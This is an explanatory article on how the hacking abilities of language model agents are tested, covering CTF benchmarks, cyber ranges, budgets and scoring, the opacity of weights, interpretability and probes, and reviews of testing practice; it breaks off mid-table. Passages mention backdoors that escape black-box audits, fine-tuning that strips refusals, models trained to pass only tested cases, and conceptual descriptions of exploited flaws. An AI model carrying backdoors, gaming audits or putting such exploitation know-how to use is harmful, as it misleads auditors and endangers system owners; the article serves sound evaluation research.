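# The opacity of large language models and the empirical testing of their offensive security abilities

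## What is tested when a language model is tested on hacking?

To test a large language model's hacking ability, testers have it attack a computer system they control and record how far it gets. University groups, government institutes and the companies that build the models run such tests. They want to know whether a model could break into a network by itself or help a person do it, and they have to test this because nobody can yet work out the answer from the model's internals. The score depends on the model, but also on the software around it, the task, the testers' budget and what they count as a success.

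### Models, weights and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Given some text, it calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights in small steps until the model predicts a very large body of text well, and later rounds train it to give useful answers. After that the weights stay fixed, but the same prompt can still lead to different answers because the software usually picks tokens partly by chance.

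Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Other developers keep their models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access. Early research on hacking relied heavily on closed models. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on LLM-driven attacks, and all but one used a closed model from OpenAI.

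A model by itself can write a command but cannot run it. In PentestGPT, a research system from 2023, a human operator typed in each command and copied the result back (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*). A harness is ordinary software that does the operator's job. It sends the model a prompt with the task and a list of tools. When the model's text contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the text and calls the model again. Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so many harnesses also replace older output with a summary. The model and the harness together form an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions that a test of an agent measures the two together.

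### What an attacker does

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them, and the tasks in LLM tests mostly follow the stages of that work. He et al. list these stages as reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement and reporting. Reconnaissance means finding out which machines exist and what they run. Scanning means searching for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its setup that let an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or small program that uses such a flaw, and it often gives the attacker only an ordinary user's rights on one machine. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, defines privilege escalation as gaining higher-level access within the system and lateral movement as gaining access to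 additional systems.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, and a model can be much better at one than at the other. In a 2024 experiment that He and colleagues describe, Richard Fang and his co-workers tested GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 15 known flaws. It succeeded 87% of the time when given a written description of the flaw and 7% of the time without one. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the first results on CyberGym-E2E, a much larger benchmark from 2026, showed a similar gap. The agent succeeded 82.3% of the time when it only had to write the repair, and 7.6% when it had to find the flaw, demonstrate it and repair it.

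Descriptions of known flaws usually come from a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each entry has an identifier with a year and a number, and people in the field call the flaw "a CVE". A one-day is a publicly known flaw that some owners have not yet repaired on their machines. A zero-day is a flaw that has no repair yet, commonly because the software's maker does not know of it. Happe and Cito use the word more narrowly, for flaws that attackers exploit before defenders have a remedy. Test reports can use it much more broadly. One paper in their review has "zero-day vulnerabilities" in its title, yet its 15 test cases came from the CVE catalogue, so the flaws were at most new to the agents.

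### The kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions. SecBench, for instance, has questions from many areas of security, and software can grade the answers. Such a test measures what a model knows. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) points out that it usually doesn't involve an investigation in which the evidence changes as the model works.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges come from competitions and courses for human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a system or a file, and players submit it to prove that they broke in. Challenges may involve websites, weak encryption, compiled programs or traces that an intruder left on a disk. Cybench, one of the most common benchmarks in this literature, collects 40 challenges from professional competitions. In some competitions, teams defend their own machines while attacking those of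 others, but every benchmark that Happe and Cito reviewed consisted of stand-alone challenges without a live opponent.

Other testers install a version of a real program with a catalogued flaw on an isolated machine and have the agent try to exploit it. CVE-Bench uses 40 such flaws in web applications, and ExploitGym has 898 cases, some of them in the Linux kernel and in V8, the engine that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. These tests differ in how much the agent is told at the start. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, includes results on ExploitBench, where the agent is given the vulnerability and only has to develop the exploit.

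A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines that an agent must chain many steps to get through. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Harder ranges followed, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest of them with their cyber safeguards off.

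Testers can also run an agent on real software, in which nobody has planted flaws for it to find. There is no answer key, so someone has to check each flaw the agent reports. It can also be unclear how the targets were chosen. Fang's group tried its agents on 50 websites beyond its own test sites, and Happe and Cito describe the provenance of those 50 as undefined.

### One run, from prompt to flag

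Suppose a tester has built a CTF challenge called Lantern, a small website where members keep private notes, with the flag in the administrator's note. Under the rules that Kassianik and colleagues used in their Cybench tests, the agent has a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers. It may submit three times, and the run fails if it costs more than $2.10. The agent works from one machine and Lantern runs on another, connected by a private network. Al-Kaswan and Vízner (2026) used this layout for their benchmark DeepRed in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* and kept the full trace of every run, meaning the ordered record of commands and replies.

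The tester first picks a model and records its snapshot, one exact version with a date, because a developer can change the model behind a product name. Even then, two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies. One company may, for example, store the weights at lower precision to save money.

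The model then receives a prompt with Lantern's address and a request to retrieve a flag from the server. If the prompt included one more sentence saying that the weakness is in how the site recognises its administrator, the model would only have to exploit the weakness, instead of having to find it first.

The model's first command fetches the front page, and the harness returns the page's code. Over the next few turns, the agent lists the site's other pages, opens an ordinary account and writes a note. The tester's choice of tools affects the result, because a ready-made web scanner might have saved several of these turns and internet access might have let the agent look up a published solution. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark with web targets and internal networks, gives agents the common tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, along with some extra tools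 and short instructions for using them.

The agent guesses at the administrator's password without success, then spends a while testing the search box, which turns out to be secure. Next, it tests whether the site relies on a value in the visitor's browser to identify the administrator. A short Python script confirms that it does, and the server returns the administrator's note. By this point the run has cost 95 cents. Under a cap of 80 cents, it would have stopped somewhere around the search box and been recorded as a failure.

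Kassianik and colleagues measured this effect on Cybench using runs of one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. Its success rate was 76.1% when they counted only the challenges it had solved for $0.80 or less, and 86.4% with the full $2.10. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, states that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Budgets are also set in different units. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports tests capped at $3 per attempt, while AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per run on its harder CTF tasks.

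A spending limit is only one way to end a run. *AgentCyberRange* ends a web task after 150 steps, a task inside a network after 500, and any task after two hours, or earlier if the agent declares the task complete. Kassianik and colleagues also stopped a run at the first refusal they detected, when the model produced an apology or a policy statement and no command. Under that rule, a detected refusal at Lantern's login page would have ended the run.

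The administrator's note contains two odd-looking strings. The agent submits the wrong one first, then the right one. The scorer is a few lines of code that search the answer for the flag, ignoring capitalization, and it records a success. If the tester had allowed only one submission, the same trace would have counted as a failure. Most benchmarks in the survey by He and colleagues give 1 for a complete solution and 0 for anything less, so an agent that reaches the note but submits the wrong string gets the same score as one that never gets past the front page. Al-Kaswan and Vízner instead give partial credit for reaching checkpoints, which they derived from published solutions.

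### From one run to a claim about the model

The two machines, the website and its flag make up a testbed. Happe and Cito use Merriam-Webster's definitions: a testbed is any means of testing something in development, a baseline is an initial set of data for comparison, and a benchmark is a standard for judging others. A baseline for Lantern might be the result of an ordinary web scanner, or of a security student working for an afternoon. Lantern would become a benchmark, or more likely one task in a benchmark, once other teams ran their agents on it under the same rules and compared the results.

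They would compare success rates. If the agent finds the flag in three runs out of five, its success rate on Lantern is 60%. A benchmark score is usually an average over tasks. Kassianik and colleagues ran each Cybench challenge three times, averaged the three results, and then averaged over all the challenges. Agents with the same average can perform very differently. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others gets 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. Some reports use a more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each run on Lantern really has a 60% chance of success and the runs are independent, three attempts all fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so pass@3 is about 94%. The same agent could therefore be reported at 60% or 94%, so a reader has to know which measure a report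 uses.

A test is reproducible if another team, following the report, gets the same result. For Lantern, that team would need the website's files and a record of every choice the tester made. NAAIMES advises testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and the settings for generating and scoring answers, and to keep the full logs. Even with these, the second team can hope to match the success rate within some margin, but should not expect an identical trace. Outputs vary even when the tester sets the randomness of token selection to zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

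Generalisation is whether the result holds for other models, tasks, times or real targets. The 60% might not hold on a second website with a different flaw, or for next year's snapshot of the same model. Lantern also has no security staff or alarms, which a company's live website may well have. NAAIMES uses the term external validity for the step from test conditions to real ones.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If the builder of Lantern had left a copy of the flag in a public file, an agent could have scored 60%, or 100%, by finding the file. Every other team would have reproduced the score, but it would not have supported a report that the model "can break into websites". Claims about what AI systems can do often don't match what the benchmark measured, and NIST lists this among the open questions of AI measurement. Happe and Cito apply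 the idea to whole benchmarks by asking how closely the tasks resemble the work of security practitioners. CTF collections include forensics and the analysis of compiled programs, but penetration testers usually leave forensics to dedicated staff and spend more of their time looking for badly configured systems and exploiting known flaws.

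## Why can hacking ability not be read from a model's weights?

Happe and Cito write, "The opaque nature of LLMs requires employing empirical methods for their evaluation." On this view, an expert cannot work out what a model can do by studying its weights and has to test it on tasks, even though the weights hold everything that training put into the model. Happe and Cito give no argument for this claim. An argument would need more than the word "opaque", because people use that word for several obstacles. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but publishing them does little about most of these obstacles.

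### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms describes three obstacles to understanding them. A company may keep its system secret. The people examining it may lack the expertise to read it. The system may also be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even experts with full access cannot follow it.

Suppose the agent that broke into Lantern, the example website of the previous section, used a closed model. Lantern's owner cannot inspect its weights. If the developer publishes them, the weights are no longer secret, although the training data and methods may stay private. The owner doesn't understand neural networks, so the file is still of little use to them. A machine-learning researcher can open, run and change it, but the model's scale remains an obstacle, because the file contains billions of numbers with no labels to show which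 of them matter for breaking into websites.

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for knowing about the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. This definition applies to a process, whereas Burrell's obstacles concern a system. Humphreys stresses that code in a file becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it. Likewise, a model's weights can be used in an attack only when a machine runs the model. The attack on Lantern was a long series of calculations, interrupted repeatedly by the website's replies.

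In some simulations, many simple individuals follow simple rules and together produce patterns that are not written into any of the rules. Humphreys argues that modellers can find these patterns only by running the simulation. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. Similarly, each weight in a language model is easy to print but doesn't show whether the model will, for example, detect that a site trusts a value in the visitor's browser. Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes this to include the fact that no one can tell how the network represents the thing it models.

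Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. If every addition counts, simulations are opaque, but hardly anyone needs to know every addition. The opacity disappears if only the main stages count, since a scientist may know them all. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits language models better because research can make a model somewhat less opaque without making it transparent, and because a model's opacity can be compared with that of an ordinary program.

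### From opacity to testing

Programmers write an ordinary program to do particular things, which they usually record in a specification, a manual or at least the names of its functions. A trained model has no such record. Developers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, and training then finds weights that score well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A developer can list the skills it hoped for, but the model may lack some of them and have others that nobody listed.

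Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", they write. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

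Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web page code, but in several hundred attempts to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

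The statement about training comes from the developer, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out training that improved hacking indirectly. The company wanted a model that programs well, and programming overlaps with hacking, so the case does not show that hacking skill can appear without related training. It shows that a list of training goals can omit an important ability, even when the people who wrote the list have the weights and all the records. Carlini and colleagues say they found the ability during testing.

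Ability also depends on things outside the weights. The agent got into Lantern because the site identified its administrator by a value in the visitor's browser. If the owner fixes that flaw, the model's success rate on Lantern may fall to zero even though its weights haven't changed. A different harness or budget can also change the result, as the runs at different spending limits showed.

Let *p*(*W*, *H*, *T*, *B*) be the probability that a run succeeds, given the weights *W*, the harness *H*, the target *T* and the budget *B*. Calculating *p* exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all successful runs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>4,699</sup>, different texts of 1,000 tokens, and many runs are much longer. Nobody can compute this sum or knows a formula that avoids it.

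Running the agent avoids this problem because its success rate over repeated runs is an estimate of *p*. Testing is therefore a way to work out a consequence of the weights, harness and target together when nobody has a more direct method.

### Comparison with an ordinary attack tool

A reviewer can tell what a simple password-guessing script will do by reading its source code, before anyone runs it. If the script tries the thousand most common passwords on a login page, the reviewer can see that it will send up to a thousand guesses and stop when one works. The reviewer can also see that the script can't exploit a weakness in the site's search box, because no line of the code deals with search boxes. A reviewer of a model's weights has no comparable way to notice that an ability is missing.

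Code review has limits too. The reviewer knows what the script will attempt on Lantern, but not whether it will get in, because that depends on the administrator's password. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. In practice, experts also overlook what programs do in rare conditions, even when the code is public.

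Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. For one video format, FFmpeg keeps a table of which section of a frame each block of pixels belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no section yet". Normal videos have only a few sections per frame, but a specially made video could have so many that a real section received that number, and FFmpeg would then write data in the wrong place. The weakness dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. According to Carlini and colleagues, every human reviewer and automated test since then had missed it. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a typical attempt, it read the code to guess at a flaw and then ran the program to check.

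So programmers also have to test, and code and weights differ only in degree, in line with Beisbart's definition, but the difference is large. Once someone points out the FFmpeg flaw, any competent programmer can trace how the table leads to the crash. Researchers usually cannot explain a language model's ability in this way, even when they have watched the model use it many times.

### Can researchers read the internals?

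Interpretability research tries to provide such accounts. Its mechanistic branch looks for the internal calculations that produce a behaviour. If it succeeded completely, the argument above would lose its main support. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand of it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

The most direct method would be to read the weights themselves. Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could work out the purpose of a small network from its raw weights. Critics answered that the report mixed reading weights with analysing a network by running code. Liu and Yang (2026) separated the two in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most of the networks, they planted a relationship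 for Astra to find, such as a risk that starts to rise once a laboratory value passes a threshold.

With only the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the threshold in three of three runs but a relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three. In the failed replies, Astra wrote that it could not carry out the numerical sweep it had planned. When Liu and Yang gave it a tool for calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions.

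That last result supports the case for testing, because Astra succeeded by feeding inputs to the network and looking at its outputs. The networks were also tiny. A language model with 3 billion weights, which is small today, has more than 860,000 times as many weights as the network on which unaided reading became unreliable. And a threshold in a laboratory value is far simpler to find than an ability to break into websites.

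Training a model to read weights helps only partly. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a 3-billion-weight model that learned to predict the output of very small language models from their weights. Its accuracy stuck at 45% when it had to combine several calculation steps at once, and the paper concludes that "The bottleneck is not access to weights but algorithmic composition". Accuracy rose as high as 99% when ordinary code did part of the arithmetic, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), so the improvement again came from carrying out the calculation. Researchers also still test weight reading with narrow questions. In the ten tasks of *WeightBench* (2026), an agent must answer from the weights without running the network, for instance by naming the environment in which a small network trained or the concept that a later round of training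 taught.

Other researchers study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) looked for the circuits, or groups of parts that together produce a behaviour, that language models use to recognise vulnerable code. It found parts that respond to signs of safe code, and the model classed code as vulnerable when these parts were inactive. Removing layer 11 of the network cut detection from 100% to 6%, and switching off just 20 neurons in layer 7 cut it by half.

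This finding provides information about a security skill that a test score could not. For example, it suggests that such a model might miss a flaw in code that also contains familiar signs of safety, which a tester could check. But the researchers needed the model's answers to know that removing a layer cut detection from 100% to 6%. That effect is also hard to interpret, because a skill can depend on a layer without residing there. And recognising vulnerable code is only one part of an attack.

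A probe is a simpler tool that calculates a score, *v*·*h* + *b*, from a list of activations *h*. Researchers choose the numbers *v* and *b* so that the score separates two sets of labelled examples, such as safe and vulnerable code. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) found information about code security in the activations that did not reach the model's answers. Such findings should worry anyone who relies on answers alone, since a better prompt or more training might bring the information out. However, the model might not use the information that a probe extracts, and Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from its presence.

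Developers already use probes to detect attempts to use models for hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect people who misuse the company's Gemini models for cyberattacks. Existing designs worked on short inputs but had trouble with long ones, so the team built new designs and tested them on long conversations and against deliberate attempts to fool them. These probes estimate whether a conversation is about an attack, not whether the model would succeed at it.

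Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and safety, also uses different methods to monitor the model and to assess its ability. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, Anthropic uses probes to monitor for misuse. As evidence of ability, the summary cites the flaws the model found when working as an agent and its scores on benchmarks, nearly all of which it had saturated.

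To train a probe that measures hacking ability, researchers would need examples labelled "this model can solve the task" or "this model cannot", and those labels would have to come from tests. They would then need to test the probe on other models, because a probe that works on one might not work on another. A model's own account of its skills and its written reasoning cannot replace these tests, since neither is reliable.

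### Can training records replace tests?

One might expect a model that had never seen an exploit to be unable to write one. Someone with the training records could search them for exploit code, security courses and solutions to CTF challenges, and check whether the developer rewarded the model for solving security tasks.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, examine what an auditor can conclude from access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, or the finished model. Models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and robustness. So can models trained with the same procedure, partly because their initial weights differ. Cen and Alur conclude that only access to the finished model avoids this problem.

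Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula early might have asked why reactions counted for so much, but would have had to look at the posts to learn which ones benefited.

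Training records also give only limited evidence of a language model's hacking ability. A large collection of exploits in the training data is a reason to test the model for exploitation, but the size of the collection can't predict a success rate unless someone has measured how the two are related in other models. A lack of exploits in the data is even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, general skill at programming and reasoning was enough to make Mythos Preview good at exploits. An agent with internet access can also look up what its model never learned.

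Barez and colleagues cover training-data attribution, a more refined use of records. Some of these methods search the data for passages that match a model's output word for word. Others estimate how the output would change if a given example had counted for more or less in training. These methods might show whether an exploit that a model wrote resembles one in its training data, which is very important for judging test results. But they start from an output, so someone has to run the model first.

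### Can forecasts replace tests?

A forecaster can try to predict hacking ability from a model's size or general ability, without examining its weights. Fairly regular relations, called scaling laws, link the computation used in training to a model's average error when it predicts text. Developers can use them to estimate that error before they train a large model. But exploits make up a very small part of the text, so the average error reveals little about how well a model handles them.

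A general score comes somewhat closer. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) uses its own version of ECI, an index that combines many benchmark results in one number. A common formula for predicting a security skill from such a number is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bG*, where *G* is the general score and *p* is the success rate on some security task. The forecaster fits *a* and *b* to earlier models' results on that task, so the forecast relies on tests from the outset.

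Suppose one model solved an exploitation task 2% of the time, and its successor, with a general score ten points higher, solved it 4% of the time. For a model that scores another ten points higher, the formula gives about 8%, which may be roughly right if progress is steady. But in the Firefox experiment, a forecaster would have had only two successes in several hundred attempts to extrapolate from, and the next model succeeded 181 times. Almost any slope would have been compatible with so few successes.

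Other testers confirm that the change was more than the usual progress. The AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models, even though results in the field were already improving fast. Two years before, the best models could barely complete tasks for beginners. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* to judge the size of the jump, and found a major advance in exploit development. It turned to security benchmarks even though general scores were available, which suggests that general scores were not enough to judge hacking ability.

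A single general score also describes these models poorly because their skills are uneven. Shortly before the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. A forecaster would need a separate formula for each of those skills, based on separate test results. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, so the forecaster has no new data on the strongest.

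Forecasts are still useful because, unlike tests, they can be made before the model exists. A developer that expects a jump in general ability can prepare harder test tasks and decide in advance who will get access. Testing the model later shows how good the forecast was.

### Is testing from the outside enough?

All this supports testing, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers should do more than send prompts and read the answers. Auditors with black-box access can only choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and activations and train the model further.

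Part of their case is that a model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and those guesses shape the result. Auditors can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. Developers who know the test can also train a model to behave well on the tested cases without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for dangerous inputs much more efficiently.

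Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning, or further training, on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid such safety measures. A model that refuses to attack Lantern may therefore still be able to do so. If its weights are public, an attacker can try to remove the refusals, and an auditor who can only send prompts will not find out what the model does without them.

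Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always sufficient. They defend it as the minimum because it yields evidence about the particular model that people will use, and because auditors can apply the same test to models with quite different designs. Their reply does not answer most of Casper and colleagues' objections, but the two papers have much in common, since auditors with white-box access also rely on observing the model's behaviour. White-box access improves these tests, but auditors who have trained the refusals out of a model still have to give it a task and see what it does, and those who have calculated a dangerous input still have to enter it.

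In Liu and Yang's experiment, Astra did as well without the weights as with them, but this is only weak evidence against Casper and colleagues. The networks had at most 20 inputs, and the planted relationships affected the predictions for many patients, so a systematic sweep was bound to find them. A backdoor in a language model may depend on one phrase among an astronomical number of possible texts. White-box methods should help most with backdoors of this kind, which the experiment did not test.

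Casper and colleagues give one reason to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. Prompts can show that a model has a problem, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can guarantee that it does not. The paper's example is a model that flatters users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user had seemed conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of harmless answers. For hacking, the equivalent evidence would be that a model's internals do not distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. The conclusion would depend on the quality of the classifier, which researchers would have to test on models known to make this distinction. Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

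How much access an auditor needs also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a model *f*, which complies with a rule if some quantity *g*(*f*) is zero or less. For hacking, *g*(*f*) could be the model's success rate on a set of attacks minus an agreed limit. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, the developer gains nothing by giving access to it, since missing evidence works in the developer's favour. Presuming that the model does not comply gives the developer a reason to offer the weights, the records and anything else that might help show the model is safe.

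### A claim of principle or of present practice?

The claim that hacking ability "must be tested" is partly true in principle. A model's success rate on Lantern depends on the website, the harness and the budget as well as the weights, so no one could derive it from the weights alone, however well they understood them.

Given all of those and the random numbers used to pick tokens, a person could in theory do the calculation on paper, because it is finite. In practice it would take too long. A model with 3 billion weights needs roughly 6 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so a person doing one per second without a break would need about 190 years per token. Humphreys calls ignoring such limits when discussing simulations "a philosophical fantasy". Anyone who did finish would have run the model by hand, so they would still have tested it.

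A method of reading hacking ability from a model's weights would be a true alternative to running the model only if it were shorter, and nobody has shown that such a method is impossible. Humphreys argues that some patterns in simulations can be found only by running the simulation, but he does not show that hacking ability is one of them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, meaning that nobody may be in a position to understand them, because they form their own models of the patterns in the data. This explains why such systems are hard to understand, but it does not rule out that researchers will learn to understand them, and the work on circuits suggests that they can already understand small parts.

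Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will hold without loading it until it breaks, because generations of tests on steel and beams have given them formulas they trust. Interpretability researchers could similarly skip some security tests on a new model if they had a measure of model internals that had correctly predicted test results for many other models, including models that played no part in its design. None of the methods described here has such a record for hacking, so Happe and Cito's claim that testing is required holds for the models of 2026.

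## How have researchers tested language models on security tasks?

Two groups have studied whether researchers test language models well enough to get reliable results. Both read other people's papers and counted what the authors did. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers about attacks. A team of 15 researchers, mostly at German institutes, searched a larger and more varied collection of papers for nine common pitfalls.

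### Nineteen papers on attacks

Happe and Cito used Google Scholar to find ten surveys of the field, collected papers they discussed, and followed references to more. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, date from between 2023 and May 2025, present a working system in which a language model carries out attacks, and report results from a documented testbed. The 19 papers that qualified describe 18 systems, because two cover the same project.

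The testbeds contained from one to 200 tasks, with a median of 15. The studies compared a median of three models and gave each model a median of five runs. A study with these median values would make 15 × 3 × 5 = 225 attempts, but only five per model on each task. Four of the 18 studies did not report the number of runs, and two gave each model a single run. The review's text gives a range of one to six runs, but its table includes a study with ten, and the reported average of 4.6 is correct only if that study is included.

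Only half of the studies stated a limit on how long a run could last, though such limits affect the score. The stated limits ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from 10 minutes to 48 hours.

Happe and Cito's table marks 13 of the 18 testbeds as released, but most of these reuse CTF machines that were already public. By the count in their text, only one of the six benchmarks that researchers built themselves was public. Another team could rebuild two more from the CVE numbers in the papers, but the papers on the remaining three give only rough categories of attack. Reusing public machines has drawbacks too, because commercial training platforms such as Hack The Box typically don't publish build instructions and don't guarantee that the software on a machine stays the same.

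Practice machines can also contain too many flaws. In an early study, Happe and Cito tested models on lin.security, a Linux machine with several ways to gain higher privileges. The models kept using the same easy ones, so the researchers learned little about whether the models could use the others. For a later study, Happe, Cito and a colleague built a separate machine for each kind of flaw.

All 18 studies recorded whether the agent completed each task, but only six also recorded how far it got. In one, human penetration testers read the traces and identified the steps. AutoPenBench, a benchmark of 33 tasks, has a list of expected steps for each task. A language model compares the trace with the list, and humans check the comparison. Such a list can miss real progress. If it includes the tool cme and the agent uses the newer version, nxc, the step may not count. Cybench has an optional mode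 that tracks progress by asking the agent questions during the task, such as where the account credentials are, but the questions also reveal what to look for.

A success rate of 40% means little without a baseline to compare it with. In Happe and Cito's table, ten of the 18 studies have none. Seven compared their agent with an earlier LLM system, in five cases PentestGPT. Two ran ordinary security tools, and one used human testers. These comparisons can also mislead. PentestGPT's results depend partly on the person who types in its commands. The web scanner ZAP, in its "baseline" mode, stops after one minute by default, so an agent that works for an hour should beat it easily.

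Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model and a limit of at least 32 steps per run. They based both numbers on the averages in the papers they reviewed, not on a calculation of how many runs a reliable estimate needs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) used 400 runs to study how much results vary.

Most of their other advice answers gaps they had found:

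- Researchers should test at least one leading model and one open-weight model, and if possible one small enough for a desktop computer.
- They should publish the testbed or instructions for building it, together with a baseline and the settings of any tool that produced it.
- Each copy of a testbed should have its own random usernames, passwords and file paths, so that a memorised solution no longer fits. It should also contain canaries, which are marker strings that help to show whether the testbed has ended up in a model's training data.
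- Where researchers track partial progress, they should define each step by its result, such as a stolen password, and not by a particular command.
- Papers should give success rates for every model and task, the cost in dollars, and an overview of the commands and errors.

They also call for tests that include attacks in which one step depends on another, even if these are messier to score. Testbeds often split such attacks into separate exercises, which makes results easier to analyse but leaves out the planning.

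### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues searched the 2023 and 2024 programmes of eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering. From more than 1,000 candidates they kept 72 papers whose main contribution depended on a language model. Two reviewers read each paper independently, judged whether each of nine pitfalls was present, and then discussed their differences. Agreement averaged 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, so the reported pitfall rates involve a fair amount of judgement.

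| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model, for example its snapshot. | 62 (86%) |
| Data leakage | The model has trained on test material, or on data that it would not normally have in practice. | 47 (65%) |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors draw conclusions about models that they did not test. | 34 (47%) |
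| Context truncation | The input is longer than the model can take in, so the software cuts part of it off. | 24 (33%) |
| Prompt sensitivity | The authors use one fixed prompt for all models, or a prompt too vague for the task, so its wording may decide the result. | 23 (32%) |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features that happen to go with the right answer but have nothing to do with the task. | 22 (31%) |
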